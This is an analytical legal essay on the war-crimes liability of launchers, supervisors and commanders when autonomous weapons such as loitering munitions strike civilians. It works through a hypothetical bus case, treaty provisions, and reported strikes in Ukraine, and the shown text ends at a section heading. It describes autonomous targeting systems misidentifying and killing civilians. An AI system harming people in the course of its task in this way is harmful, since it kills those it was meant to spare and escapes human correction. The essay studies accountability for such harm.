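# Liability of operators and commanders who watch an autonomous weapon kill unlawfully and do not stop it

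## Supervised autonomous weapons and the law that applies to the person watching

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most of those in service have a supervisor, who watches through a sensor feed and has the means to abort attacks. If the weapon attacks people protected by the laws of war while the supervisor watches and does nothing, it is hard to determine whether the supervisor is guilty of a crime. The supervisor neither chose the target nor fired at it, but may have been able to save the people who died. The same difficulty arises for the commander, the superior who can give the supervisor orders, whether or not the commander is watching.

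### How supervision on the loop works

Supervision begins before launch, when a person sets the type of target the weapon may attack, the area it may search and how long it may search. A "target profile" specifies the type of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses this term for a generalised description of a kind of object. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, gives as examples the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. A profile for tanks therefore describes tanks in general, not the particular tanks a scout saw that morning.

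Once active, the weapon searches the area. Its sensors measure signals such as heat, movement, shape or radio emissions, and its software compares the readings with the target profile. A close enough match triggers the attack. The process does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because they also strike whatever sets them off. In every case, the person who activated the weapon does not choose, and probably does not know, which object it will hit, or exactly when and where.

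A data link carries the picture to the supervisor's screen, which typically labels each object the software has classified and gives an alert when the weapon locks on to one. The supervisor can send a command to abort, but if none arrives in time, the weapon attacks. The picture and the command both take a moment to travel, so the supervisor has somewhat less time to abort than it appears from the screen.

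A person is "on the loop" when the weapon acts by itself while they watch and can abort. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack, so if they are distracted or unsure and do nothing, the attack does not happen. On the loop, the same hesitation lets it go ahead. "Out of the loop" means that nobody can intervene after activation, so any blame has to rest on what people did earlier. The difference between being in and on the loop matters considerably in criminal law because approving a strike is an act, whereas failing to abort one is an omission, and courts are much more cautious about punishing omissions.

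The three labels describe how people use a weapon, so the same model can fall under different labels. Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. However, Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that in 2023 the company's chief executive described a practice in which the operator makes the final call on each attack, which would put the operator in the loop. Human control can also decrease without anyone deciding to reduce it. If jamming cuts the data link and the weapon keeps searching for targets, a supervisor who was on the loop is now out of it.

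### Weapons in use and the American definition

The oldest supervised weapons are defensive. Close-in weapon systems, such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, shoot down missiles that approach a ship. The Patriot air defence system has an automatic mode in which it engages incoming threats unless its crew stops it. Loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find something to hit, extend the same principle to attack:

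- The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s.
- Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and it can reportedly select and attack targets with no operator involved at all.
- The Turkish Kargu-2 is a disputed case. Some analysts think it attacked retreating forces in Libya autonomously, while its manufacturer, STM, rejects that description.

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present. A person supervising a naval gun on the open sea will seldom have to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. But the ICRC also sees militaries moving towards offensive loitering munitions, swarms and a wider range of targets, and human supervision matters much more in those uses.

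No international treaty contains an accepted definition of autonomous weapons. Gaeta and Bo, in their *Introduction* to a January 2024 special issue of the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, cite a count of at least twelve competing definitions. They think legal responsibility can be assessed without choosing among them, because what matters is how autonomy affects the process of choosing and attacking targets. That seems right for a criminal case, though official definitions help to establish what a particular military expected of its operators.

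The most influential official text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which are designed to let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. Just Security treats this as the closest American equivalent of "on the loop". The definition concerns design, so the classification alone does not show that a supervisor could have stopped a particular strike. A broken communications link or a very short warning may have left the operator no real chance to intervene. The definition also allows for some damage before the operator intervenes.

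Under the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. The distinction can be unclear in practice. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the group that a human selected. The term "in the loop" corresponds only roughly to this semi-autonomous class. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary on the directive's original version from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy.

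These definitions may soon change, or may already have changed. The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and reissued it in January 2023. On June 5, 2026 (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*), President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026, though one may exist. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it explains as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so some form of supervision will probably survive the revision. An investigator looking at a strike after June 2026 should check which version was in force that day.

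### The law of war and the law of crimes

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how parties to a war may fight. Its basic rule on targeting, known as distinction, is that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, and must spare civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Attackers must also forgo strikes expected to harm civilians excessively relative to the military advantage, and must take precautions to avoid harming civilians. These rules apply to autonomous weapons as to any other. The ICRC insists that the people who plan, decide upon or execute an attack must judge whether it is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement, whatever tasks they leave to a machine.

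Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed version of the rules for wars between states. Its Article 57(2)(b) contains the duty to suspend, which requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not ratified it, so it does not bind them as a treaty. They are still bound by customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as law and includes the ban on attacking civilians.

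International criminal law makes individuals punishable only for serious violations of these rules. State responsibility is separate, a distinction to which Gaeta and Bo give some weight. A state can owe reparation for a strike even if none of its soldiers is guilty of a crime.

The main treaty on individual guilt is the Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court and lists the war crimes it can try. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Turkey are not members, but the court can still try their soldiers for crimes committed on a member's territory or in situations that the United Nations Security Council refers to it. A supervisor would more likely face a national court or a court martial, however. Those courts apply their own country's criminal law, which may differ from the Rome Statute on several of the most important points.

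Under nearly all of these systems, a prosecutor must prove an act element and a mental element. The act element is the forbidden conduct together with any forbidden result, for example an attack on civilians. The mental element is the state of mind that must accompany it, such as intention or knowledge, and courts disagree about how far short of full intention it can fall. Both elements are in doubt for a supervisor, who has apparently done nothing and whose beliefs may have come from a label on a screen.

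Doing nothing can sometimes satisfy the act element of a crime. Under commission by omission, a court treats a person as having committed a crime because they failed to prevent a harm they had a legal duty to prevent. The Asser Institute (2023), a research centre for international law in The Hague, gives the example of someone who lets another person drown when a rescue would have been easy. The example works best for a parent or a lifeguard, because in many countries a stranger has no legal duty to rescue anyone. Where strangers do have that duty, ignoring it is usually a lesser offence than killing.

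A person can also be guilty of a crime without committing it. Suppose a soldier murders a prisoner by shooting him. A comrade who handed over the rifle, knowing what it was for, has assisted the murder. Their captain, who heard of the plan and let it proceed, may be liable under command responsibility (also called superior responsibility), which covers superiors who knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The comrade's guilt and the captain's both depend on an underlying crime, here the shooting.

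An autonomous weapon does not fit this scheme because under present law a machine cannot commit a crime. When it kills the wrong people, there may be no guilty human whom someone else helped or failed to restrain. Some scholars have proposed making the weapons criminally liable. Gaeta and Bo prefer to look for human responsibility, through existing or new legal theories, and to regulate the weapons.

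### The bus example

These rules are easier to compare when they are all applied to one invented case, called the bus example here. It adapts a case imagined by Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, in which a weapon set to attack military targets such as tanks hits a bus full of civilians instead. The adapted version adds a second bus, exact times and three people watching.

A military unit sets eight autonomous munitions to attack tanks in a fixed area. The events then run as follows:

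- At 14:00:00 one munition hits a civilian bus. The display labels the bus "tank".
- At 14:00:40 another munition locks on to a second bus. The display again reads "tank", but the picture visibly shows a bus.
- At 14:00:52 that munition hits the second bus.

The picture reaches the screens 2 seconds late, and an abort command takes 1 second to work. The supervisor watches the feed and has the means to abort. A commander sitting beside the supervisor watches the same feed and could order an abort. An observer at another base also watches it, but has no means to abort and no authority over anyone who does. None of the three acts.

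Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, these munitions are autonomous because "tanks in this area" is a type of target, not a particular formation that an operator selected. They also appear to be operator-supervised, with the supervisor on the loop, because someone can abort their attacks. This means that no human approved either strike, so a case against any of the three has to rest on what they failed to do. The classification alone does not make anyone guilty. The two strikes need separate treatment because the watchers had 40 seconds to learn something from the first before the second munition locked on.

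### Prosecutions so far

Bo's case is hypothetical, and there may be no real one. Neither the Asser Institute's October 2023 account of her article nor Gaeta and Bo's essay mentions a trial of anyone for failing to stop an autonomous weapon, but both texts are too old to rule out a more recent prosecution. In July 2026, Just Security still described the law as unsettled, at least for commanders, because it was unclear whether or how command responsibility would apply if a swarm strayed from the target its commander had approved and broke the law. For now, lawyers have to reason largely from treaties, general criminal law and trials about other kinds of conduct.

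An investigator with the feed from the bus example would first ask whether the killings were a war crime and whether the person who launched the munitions committed it. The investigator would then ask whether each watcher had a legal duty to stop the attack, what each of them knew, and whether an abort could still have worked. With those answers, the investigator could test whether the supervisor is liable for commission by omission, the commander under command responsibility, and anyone who watched for assistance or encouragement. Earlier incidents give some idea of how military authorities and courts treat people who watched unlawful or mistaken strikes, and of what supervisors' screens and logs must record for investigators to answer these questions.

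## Whether the killing was a war crime, and whether the person who launched the weapon committed it

The first strike in the bus example killed civilians, but that alone does not make it a war crime. A prosecutor must show that a particular person's conduct and state of mind both meet the definition of an offence. The obvious candidate is the launcher, the person who activated the munitions and sent them into the area. The launcher's guilt also matters to the liability of the people watching, because a charge of assistance or command responsibility requires an underlying crime, which the launcher may have committed.

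### Why the weapon cannot be the offender

Criminal law traditionally defines an act as a bodily movement, or a failure to move, that comes from a person's will. Under this definition, a weapon never acts. Even a choice its software may make that nobody predicted follows from an algorithm that people wrote and trained. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Paola Gaeta, 2024) contrasts this with the theory of Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal lawyer who defines an act as any outward physical performance, willed or not. Under Hallevy's definition, a robot that moves its hydraulic arm acts, even if a human controls the arm remotely.

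The remote-control case makes the theory hard to use. If a remote-controlled arm performs acts, so does a mine when it explodes, and the word "act" no longer distinguishes an offender from a tool. Accepting the theory would not help the person who launched the weapon either. Even if the weapon also acted, launching it would still be that person's own act, and a court would still have to ask what they intended.

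Another theory, prevalent in Germany and the Netherlands, counts any conduct that affects social life as an act. Gaeta cites the legal scholar Dafni Lima, who wrote in 2018 that AI systems were still too new to have enough social meaning for their behaviour to count as independent action. This objection to treating a machine as an offender could weaken, since AI has much more social meaning now than in 2018.

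For now, courts look for a human to hold responsible. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people in another car, and an American court convicted the driver. In Gaeta's view, the automation does not seem to have affected the outcome, because the driver still had to stay alert. The case concerned a road accident and a duty that every driver has, so it is only a loose guide to how a court would treat a soldier.

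### Why the launcher performs the attack

Gaeta separates the act in each offence from the circumstances that make the act criminal. For the crime of attacking civilians, the act is making or directing an attack, and the circumstance is that the people attacked are civilians. She argues that whoever uses an autonomous weapon for an attack performs the act, even though the algorithm finds and engages the target. If the weapon malfunctions and hits civilians, the malfunction explains how civilians came to be attacked, but the user has still made the attack. Similarly, an artillery officer whose faulty shell lands on a school has made an attack, and whether the officer is guilty depends on what the officer intended and knew.

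Gaeta rejects the possible defence that someone who aimed at tanks never "directed" an attack at a bus. The argument rests on the Elements of Crimes, the document that the International Criminal Court (ICC) uses to interpret its offences. The Elements separately require that the perpetrator directed an attack and that the object of the attack was civilian. If "directed" already meant "aimed at", the second requirement would make little sense. This seems right as a reading of the text. It means that the act element does very little to protect a launcher who made an honest mistake, so nearly all of that protection must come from the mental element.

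Gaeta asks whether an attack caused by a system failure counts as the user's act, and answers that it always does. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a 2025 article by Marta Bo, instead cites her for the view that this is unclear. Gaeta's answer would be harder to apply if an enemy took control of the munition in flight, because someone other than the launcher would then be directing it.

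The person who wrote the targeting software is a less likely defendant. A war crime must take place during an armed conflict and be connected with it, and Gaeta points out that programmers usually work in peacetime, with no particular conflict in mind. Bo has argued elsewhere that programmers could be responsible if they could foresee the risk of a crime, because they keep some control over how the weapon behaves after activation. The two views may differ less than they appear to, since a programmer who retrains a classifier during a war, using footage from that war, has a much clearer connection with the conflict than one who finished the work years earlier.

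### The offences compared

Two treaties supply the main definitions. Article 85(3) of Additional Protocol I lists "grave breaches", which member states must make criminal in their own law. Article 8(2)(b) of the Rome Statute covers wars between states.

| Offence | Act | Harm that must follow | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Article 85(3)(a) | Making civilians the object of attack | Death or serious injury | Wilful |
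| Protocol I, Article 85(3)(b) | Launching an indiscriminate attack that affects civilians | Death or serious injury | Wilful, knowing that civilian harm will be excessive |
| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(i) | Directing an attack against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities | None | Intentional |
| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) | Launching an attack that will cause excessive incidental harm to civilians | None | Intentional, knowing that the harm will be clearly excessive |

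The difference in the third column affects an investigation more than the wording suggests. Under the protocol, a prosecutor must prove that the attack killed or seriously injured people, whereas under the Rome Statute the crime of attacking civilians is complete even if every munition misses. Gaeta quotes the international lawyer Guido Acquaviva, who thinks that having to prove casualties can significantly change how investigators build a case. In the bus example, the bodies and the wreck would make the casualties and their cause fairly easy to prove. Proving them is harder when the attacking side controls the ground or when several weapons struck the same place.

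The provisions also use different verbs. To Gaeta, "directing" an attack seems to include every step of the decision to attack, while "launching" or "making" one seems limited to the actual use of violence. On that reading, an officer who sets the target profile and search area but leaves the launch to a subordinate fits more easily under Article 8(2)(b)(i), which uses "directing", than under the other provisions.

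The sharpest difference is in the mental element. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court that tried crimes from the Balkan wars of the 1990s, read "wilful" broadly. As Gaeta understands its case law, the attacker must intend to make the attack but need only be reckless as to whether the people attacked are civilians. The Elements of Crimes require intention on both points. Article 30 of the Rome Statute defines knowledge of a circumstance as awareness that it exists. Where courts draw the line between recklessness and intention affects the watchers' liability as much as the launcher's.

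The Rome Statute lists fewer war crimes for civil wars than for international ones. It punishes attacks on civilians in both, but disproportionate attacks only in international wars.

### Mistakes about the target

Under these definitions, an identification error does not automatically make anyone a criminal. Someone who attacks a bus carrying civilians, honestly believing it is a tank, does not know the victims are civilians and does not mean to attack civilians. Under the Rome Statute, such a mistake of fact is a defence because it removes the mental element of the crime. The defence depends less on whether the mistake was reasonable than on whether the attacker really made it, although judges are less likely to accept that an attacker held an unreasonable belief.

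The attack may still have broken the law of war. Some lawyers think the targeting rules implicitly allow honest and reasonable mistakes, but Gaeta thinks a mistaken strike breaches at least some of them, such as the ban on attacking civilians, whatever the attacker believed. On Gaeta's view, the state would owe reparation for the first bus. An investigator can therefore find that there was no crime without finding that the strike was lawful, and the report should state the two conclusions separately.

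### Indiscriminate attacks

Bo, in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects that errors by autonomous weapons will mostly breach the rule against indiscriminate attacks, and only rarely the rule against targeting civilians directly. Under Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

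It is unclear whether the bus example fits. The unit directed its munitions at tanks in general, within an area. A prosecutor could argue that nobody had a specific military objective in mind at launch, while the defence could argue that each munition attacks one particular object and that a profile limited to tanks is clearly military. The area probably matters more than the wording. Gaeta cites the military lawyer William Boothby for the point that even a weapon that cannot tell civilian from military objects is not indiscriminate by nature if its users intend to use it only where and when they know civilian objects are absent. Using the same munitions could therefore be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful on a bus route.

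Even if the attack was indiscriminate, no crime in the treaties squarely matches it. Article 85(3)(b) of the protocol covers indiscriminate attacks only when the attacker knows they will cause excessive harm, so in effect it punishes disproportionate attacks. The Rome Statute does the same. It also prohibits using weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, but only those that are comprehensively banned and listed in an annex to the statute, and states have never adopted such an annex. An attacker who fires into an area without caring who is there has therefore broken the law of war but may not have committed any crime listed in the treaties.

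International judges have dealt with this by extending the crime of attacking civilians to cover indiscriminate attacks. Bo traces this approach through three trial judgments. The ICTY adopted it in the cases of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat commander in central Bosnia (paragraph 180), and Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo (paragraph 57). The ICC later did the same in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander (paragraph 921). National judges have also taken this approach. Gaeta's example is the Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina's 2009 verdict on Novak Dukić.

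Treating an indiscriminate attack as an attack on civilians works reasonably well when recklessness is enough. Someone who shells a town without distinguishing soldiers from residents has accepted that residents will be among the targets, and can plausibly be said to have attacked them wilfully. This approach works much less well under the Rome Statute, because an indiscriminate attacker typically risks hitting civilians without intending to. Gaeta concludes that the ICC can probably prosecute only those indiscriminate attacks that are disproportionate. *Ntaganda* supports the opposite view, and an ICC prosecutor would certainly cite it. But the case did not involve an autonomous weapon, and a defence lawyer could fairly say that the court never explained how such a weapon's error could satisfy a requirement of intention.

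How a court reads "intentional" matters more for the person who launched the weapon than almost anything else in the definition of the crime. According to Bo, the court can punish most indiscriminate attacks if the word includes the most serious forms of risk-taking, but most of them fall outside the statute if it requires full intention or near-certainty.

### When the launch alone is enough

The easiest case is intentional misuse. Someone who launches a weapon with a target profile for buses, or who sends tank-hunting munitions into a refugee convoy because they will misclassify its tractors as armoured vehicles, is using the weapon to kill civilians. Every definition above covers this. The weapon's autonomy makes no legal difference, though it may make intent harder to prove, because the person who launched it can blame the software.

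Lawyers also treat someone who is practically certain that a result will follow as intending it, even if that person does not want it. Bo thinks both "wilful" in the protocol and "intentional" in the Rome Statute cover this state of mind. A person who launches the weapon would have it if they knew from tests that the software labels every bus as a tank, and knew that a bus was about to cross the area.

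Real error rates are seldom so high, but launching more weapons raises the chance that at least one will hit a civilian vehicle. Suppose each munition has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of eight munitions hits a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. With 60 munitions it is about 95 per cent. The person who launches 60 is close to certain that at least one will hit a civilian vehicle, without knowing which one or where.

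Whether that amounts to intention depends partly on what counts as one attack. If all 60 munitions belong to a single attack, the launcher is nearly certain that it will strike civilians. If each munition is a separate attack, the launcher expects any given one not to strike civilians. Spreading the launches over several weeks makes it more natural to treat them as separate attacks, even though the expected number of civilian deaths is the same. Legal tests developed for individual strikes do not handle this well, and a court would probably look at whether a single order and plan covered all the launches.

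The assumption that errors are independent may also be wrong. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst whom Gaeta cites, warns that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon. Errors would then cluster, so the person who launches the munitions might have a good chance of seeing no errors and a small chance of seeing eight. Clustering makes it less likely that anything goes wrong, but it makes the first error much stronger evidence that the remaining munitions will err too.

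The hardest case is the launcher who knows there is some risk of error and accepts it. Under the ICTY's reading of "wilful", accepting that risk can be enough. Bo reports that the Rome Statute excludes recklessness and that opinions differ on dolus eventualis, the related civil-law idea of accepting a risk. In *The Combatant's Stance* (2016), Jens David Ohlin, an American scholar of criminal law, argues that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon despite a known and unjustifiable risk is culpable for recklessness. On his account this is an ordinary kind of blame, but the offences available in international criminal law are poorly suited to punishing it.

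Some known risks are justifiable. All weapons miss sometimes, and someone who launches a weapon knowing that it has a 1 per cent error rate, and sends it to an evacuated front line, has not been reckless. It matters how large the risk is, how many civilians are likely to be in the area, and whether a less dangerous weapon was available.

A prosecutor might try to avoid the problem by charging a disproportionate attack under Article 8(2)(b)(iv). With eight munitions and a 5 per cent error rate, the launcher should expect to hit 0.4 civilian vehicles on average. But the offence requires knowledge that the attack *will* cause clearly excessive harm, and a launcher who knows there is a one-in-three chance of hitting a bus does not know that a bus will be hit. It is also debatable whether deaths from a direct hit on a misidentified bus are "incidental" to an attack on tanks. The charge fits better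 when a munition correctly strikes a tank parked beside a crowd.

### Two strikes that nobody could stop

Two recent attacks show how these tests work when the launch is the last human decision. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes the first, a Ukrainian operation near Bakhmut about two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones flew into a field and killed at least two combatants. It was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed anyone, although the disputed Kargu-2 reports from Libya are older. The drones' Ukrainian maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI identified the targets. A manufacturer has some reason to advertise this, and the mission data would be better evidence.

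Killing enemy soldiers in a war is normally lawful, so on the known facts the launchers committed no crime. This would change if the soldiers had surrendered or were too badly wounded to fight. Bo notes that many states admit it is still difficult to train a system to recognise such people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" inside the chosen area. If civilians had been in the field and the launchers had known it, this statement would be very strong evidence that they knew the civilians would almost certainly die.

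In the second attack, on July 6, 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing civilians. Officials that evening counted two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, according to bigmir)net's local news report *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026). The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

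The technical findings come mainly from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who spoke to the *New York Times*. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that newspaper's investigation, lists the main ones:

- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
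- Each drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so investigators could read its terrain images and the code showing which types of target it could recognise.

From this, the investigators concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it would choose its exact target itself. The target was probably propane tanks. ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, another account of the same reporting, describes the drone diving towards the station, hitting a wall and exploding into shrapnel.

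Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, but as Meduza points out, the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Reporters photographed modules from two other drones. The claim that the fatal drone carried the same computer and code therefore rests on Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. They may well be right, but a prosecutor would need the module itself and a record of who had handled it since July 6.

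Autonomy may matter less to guilt in this case than headlines suggest. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators selected a category of target, not a particular victim. But the operators reportedly did select a particular petrol station, and the law does not require an attacker to know who the victims will be. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action, for example by fuelling army vehicles, and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. If this station did not meet both conditions, the launchers intentionally directed an attack at a civilian object, which is a separate war crime under the Rome Statute. They would have committed that crime even if the drone had hit the fuel tanks and killed nobody.

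If the station was instead a lawful target, the launchers' guilt would depend on what they expected to happen to people nearby. Anyone who sends explosives at propane tanks in a working petrol station in a city must realise that civilians are likely to be there. The launchers therefore knew there was at least a risk of harming civilians, and perhaps were nearly certain of it, depending on the hour and on what they had seen of the station. Their experience with the drone would also matter. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported large numbers of these drones over the city three days before the strike, so the launchers may have known how often the drones missed.

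Neither The Insider nor Meduza mentions a criminal case over the strike, but Ukrainian prosecutors routinely open war-crimes proceedings when an attack kills civilians and may have done so here without attracting attention. The ICC could also try the launchers, because Ukraine has been a member since January 2025. Identifying them would probably be harder than choosing the charge.

### The dispute over an accountability gap

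Many critics of autonomous weapons say they create an accountability gap, in which civilians die unlawfully and no human is guilty. Kevin Jon Heller, an international criminal lawyer, argued in 2023 that the problem is overstated. His argument, as set out in Bo's 2025 reply, is that human soldiers already kill civilians by mistake without committing crimes, for example by attacking a vehicle they genuinely believe is an enemy tank. Reliable missiles also occasionally malfunction, and nobody prosecutes the people who fired them. The gap is therefore an objection to autonomous weapons in particular only if they widen it. Heller expects them to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, which would narrow it.

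Bo accepts that the existing gap is real but not that it is inevitable. Bo replies that nobody can say which side of Heller's comparison is larger, because militaries have not agreed what error rate is tolerable and lack statistics on how often humans get targets wrong. Test scores also describe performance on a sample of data, which may not carry over to a new battlefield. Bo also objects to the comparison itself, because people choose the training data and target profiles, and software shapes what people see and decide, so it is often impossible to separate human errors from machine errors.

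Bo also worries about the opposite failure, in which courts blame whoever was nearest. In some aviation accidents, the pilot was still held responsible even as automated systems took over control of the aircraft. A military court could likewise blame the person who launched a flawed weapon after receiving misleading test results. According to Bo, no one had been prosecuted as of 2025 for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon, so it is not yet clear which way courts will err.

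For a criminal trial, Heller seems right about the honest mistake. A launcher who lacked the required state of mind should be acquitted, whether the error was a person's or a classifier's. But Heller's missile example assumes that the soldier who fired the missile did not suspect it might malfunction. Launchers of autonomous weapons will often be unable to say that, because militaries test these weapons and can show launchers the resulting error rates. A soldier who misjudges one vehicle usually has no such figure in mind beforehand.

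That moves many cases out of Heller's category of innocent accidents and into Ohlin's category of accepted risks. Whether there is a gap then depends mostly on which court hears the case. A well-documented error rate makes a conviction easier where recklessness is enough, but where the law requires intention or near-certainty, it may show only that the launcher took a risk, and the gap is as wide as the critics say. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is probably right that a commander is unlikely to face prosecution when the weapon kills unforeseeably and nobody can observe it. But test reports may show that a killing was easier to foresee than it first appeared.

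### The first bus

The person who launched the eight munitions carried out the attack that hit the first bus at 14:00:00. The passengers were civilians, and if any of them died or were seriously injured, the attack also had the result that Additional Protocol I requires. The wrong label on the display does not change this. The remaining element is the person's state of mind at launch, which cannot be determined from the facts of the example.

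If the launcher had good reason to trust the software and to think the area free of civilian traffic, the first strike was a mistake and the launcher committed no war crime. If the launcher had read a test report showing that the software regularly labelled buses as tanks, and knew that buses used the road at that hour, hitting a bus was close to certain and the launcher is probably guilty under either treaty. If the launcher knew of occasional errors and some traffic but went ahead, a court that follows the ICTY could convict, provided the risk was serious and unjustified. The ICC probably could not, unless it read "intentionally" more broadly than it has so far. An investigator should therefore obtain the test reports and the launcher's briefing, and find out what the unit knew about traffic in the area, before spending much time on the video.

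If the launcher is innocent, the first strike has no obvious underlying crime. But the launcher's innocence does not clear the supervisor of liability for the second strike, because by 14:00:40 the watchers had information that the launcher lacked at launch, and the next munition could still be aborted.

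## Whether the watcher had a legal duty to stop the attack

The most likely source of a legal duty to act for a person watching an autonomous weapon is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which lists the precautions an attacker must take to spare civilians. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that failing to take a precaution is not in itself a war crime. But a charge based on an omission requires a breached duty, and the closest fit is the duty to suspend an attack in Article 57(2)(b).

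### What "cancelled or suspended" means

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as hospitals do), or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Suspending an attack only pauses it, so a supervisor who suspects a misidentification could comply by making the munition circle while they look again, if its design allows that.

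A bus full of civilians is not a military objective, so a supervisor doesn't have to weigh anything before aborting an attack on it. Excessive harm is harder to judge. If a crowd is standing beside a real tank, whether the harm would be excessive depends on how much the tank matters to the battle, which the supervisor may not know. The supervisor might have to suspend the attack and ask the commander.

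The ICRC describes the duty as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack, where "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The treaty provision has no such qualification. The difference would hardly matter for a single munition heading for a bus, because the attacker would lose only the munition by aborting it. It could matter if the only abort control stopped all eight munitions at once, and one of them was about to hit a tank that was firing on friendly troops.

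The duty applies to an "attack", and lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC treats each engagement of a target as a separate attack that starts when a person activates the weapon. It compares this to mines, where several rules on attacks take effect when soldiers lay the mine. On this view, the attack on the second bus had been under way since launch, and the supervisor could have had a duty to suspend it before the munition locked on. If an attack starts only at lock-on, there was no attack to suspend in the 40 seconds after the first strike. Article 57(1) would fill much of that gap because it requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, which Bo and colleagues note is a wider category than attacks.

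### When a fact "becomes apparent"

The protocol does not define "apparent". The word could mean that the person watching has noticed the fact, or that anyone paying attention to the available information would notice it. The second reading seems better, because the first would release a supervisor from the duty whenever they looked away. Under the second reading, a prosecutor would still have to prove the mental element of a crime to convict an inattentive supervisor.

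According to the ICRC, people responsible for an attack must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them, and must keep collecting it during the attack as far as feasible. Instructions given in advance are not enough. If a display labels a target "tank" but the camera shows a bus, the supervisor therefore cannot rely on the label alone.

When there is doubt, the protocol also presumes that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not a military objective. A supervisor who sees a bus and knows nothing more about it must therefore treat it as civilian, even though it might be carrying troops. The presumption is less helpful when the picture is so blurred that the vehicle could be a bus or a tank, because the doubt is then about what the object is rather than how the enemy is using it. Bo and colleagues add that some states do not accept the presumption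 as customary law, and that the amount of doubt needed to trigger it is unsettled.

Article 57(2)(a) requires "those who plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. This is more demanding than the duty to suspend, which only requires people to respond to what has emerged, and it applies to fewer people. It covers whoever set the target profile, chose the area or ordered the launch, but probably not a supervisor who took over monitoring after launch.

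A supervisor has a more modest duty than those who plan or decide upon an attack. They must watch carefully and react to what they see, but they do not have to send a reconnaissance drone before each strike. A prosecutor could argue that letting a munition continue is also a way of deciding upon an attack, but that would extend the duty to verify to everyone with an abort button, and the treaty would then have little reason to name planners and deciders separately.

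### How the duty reaches individual soldiers

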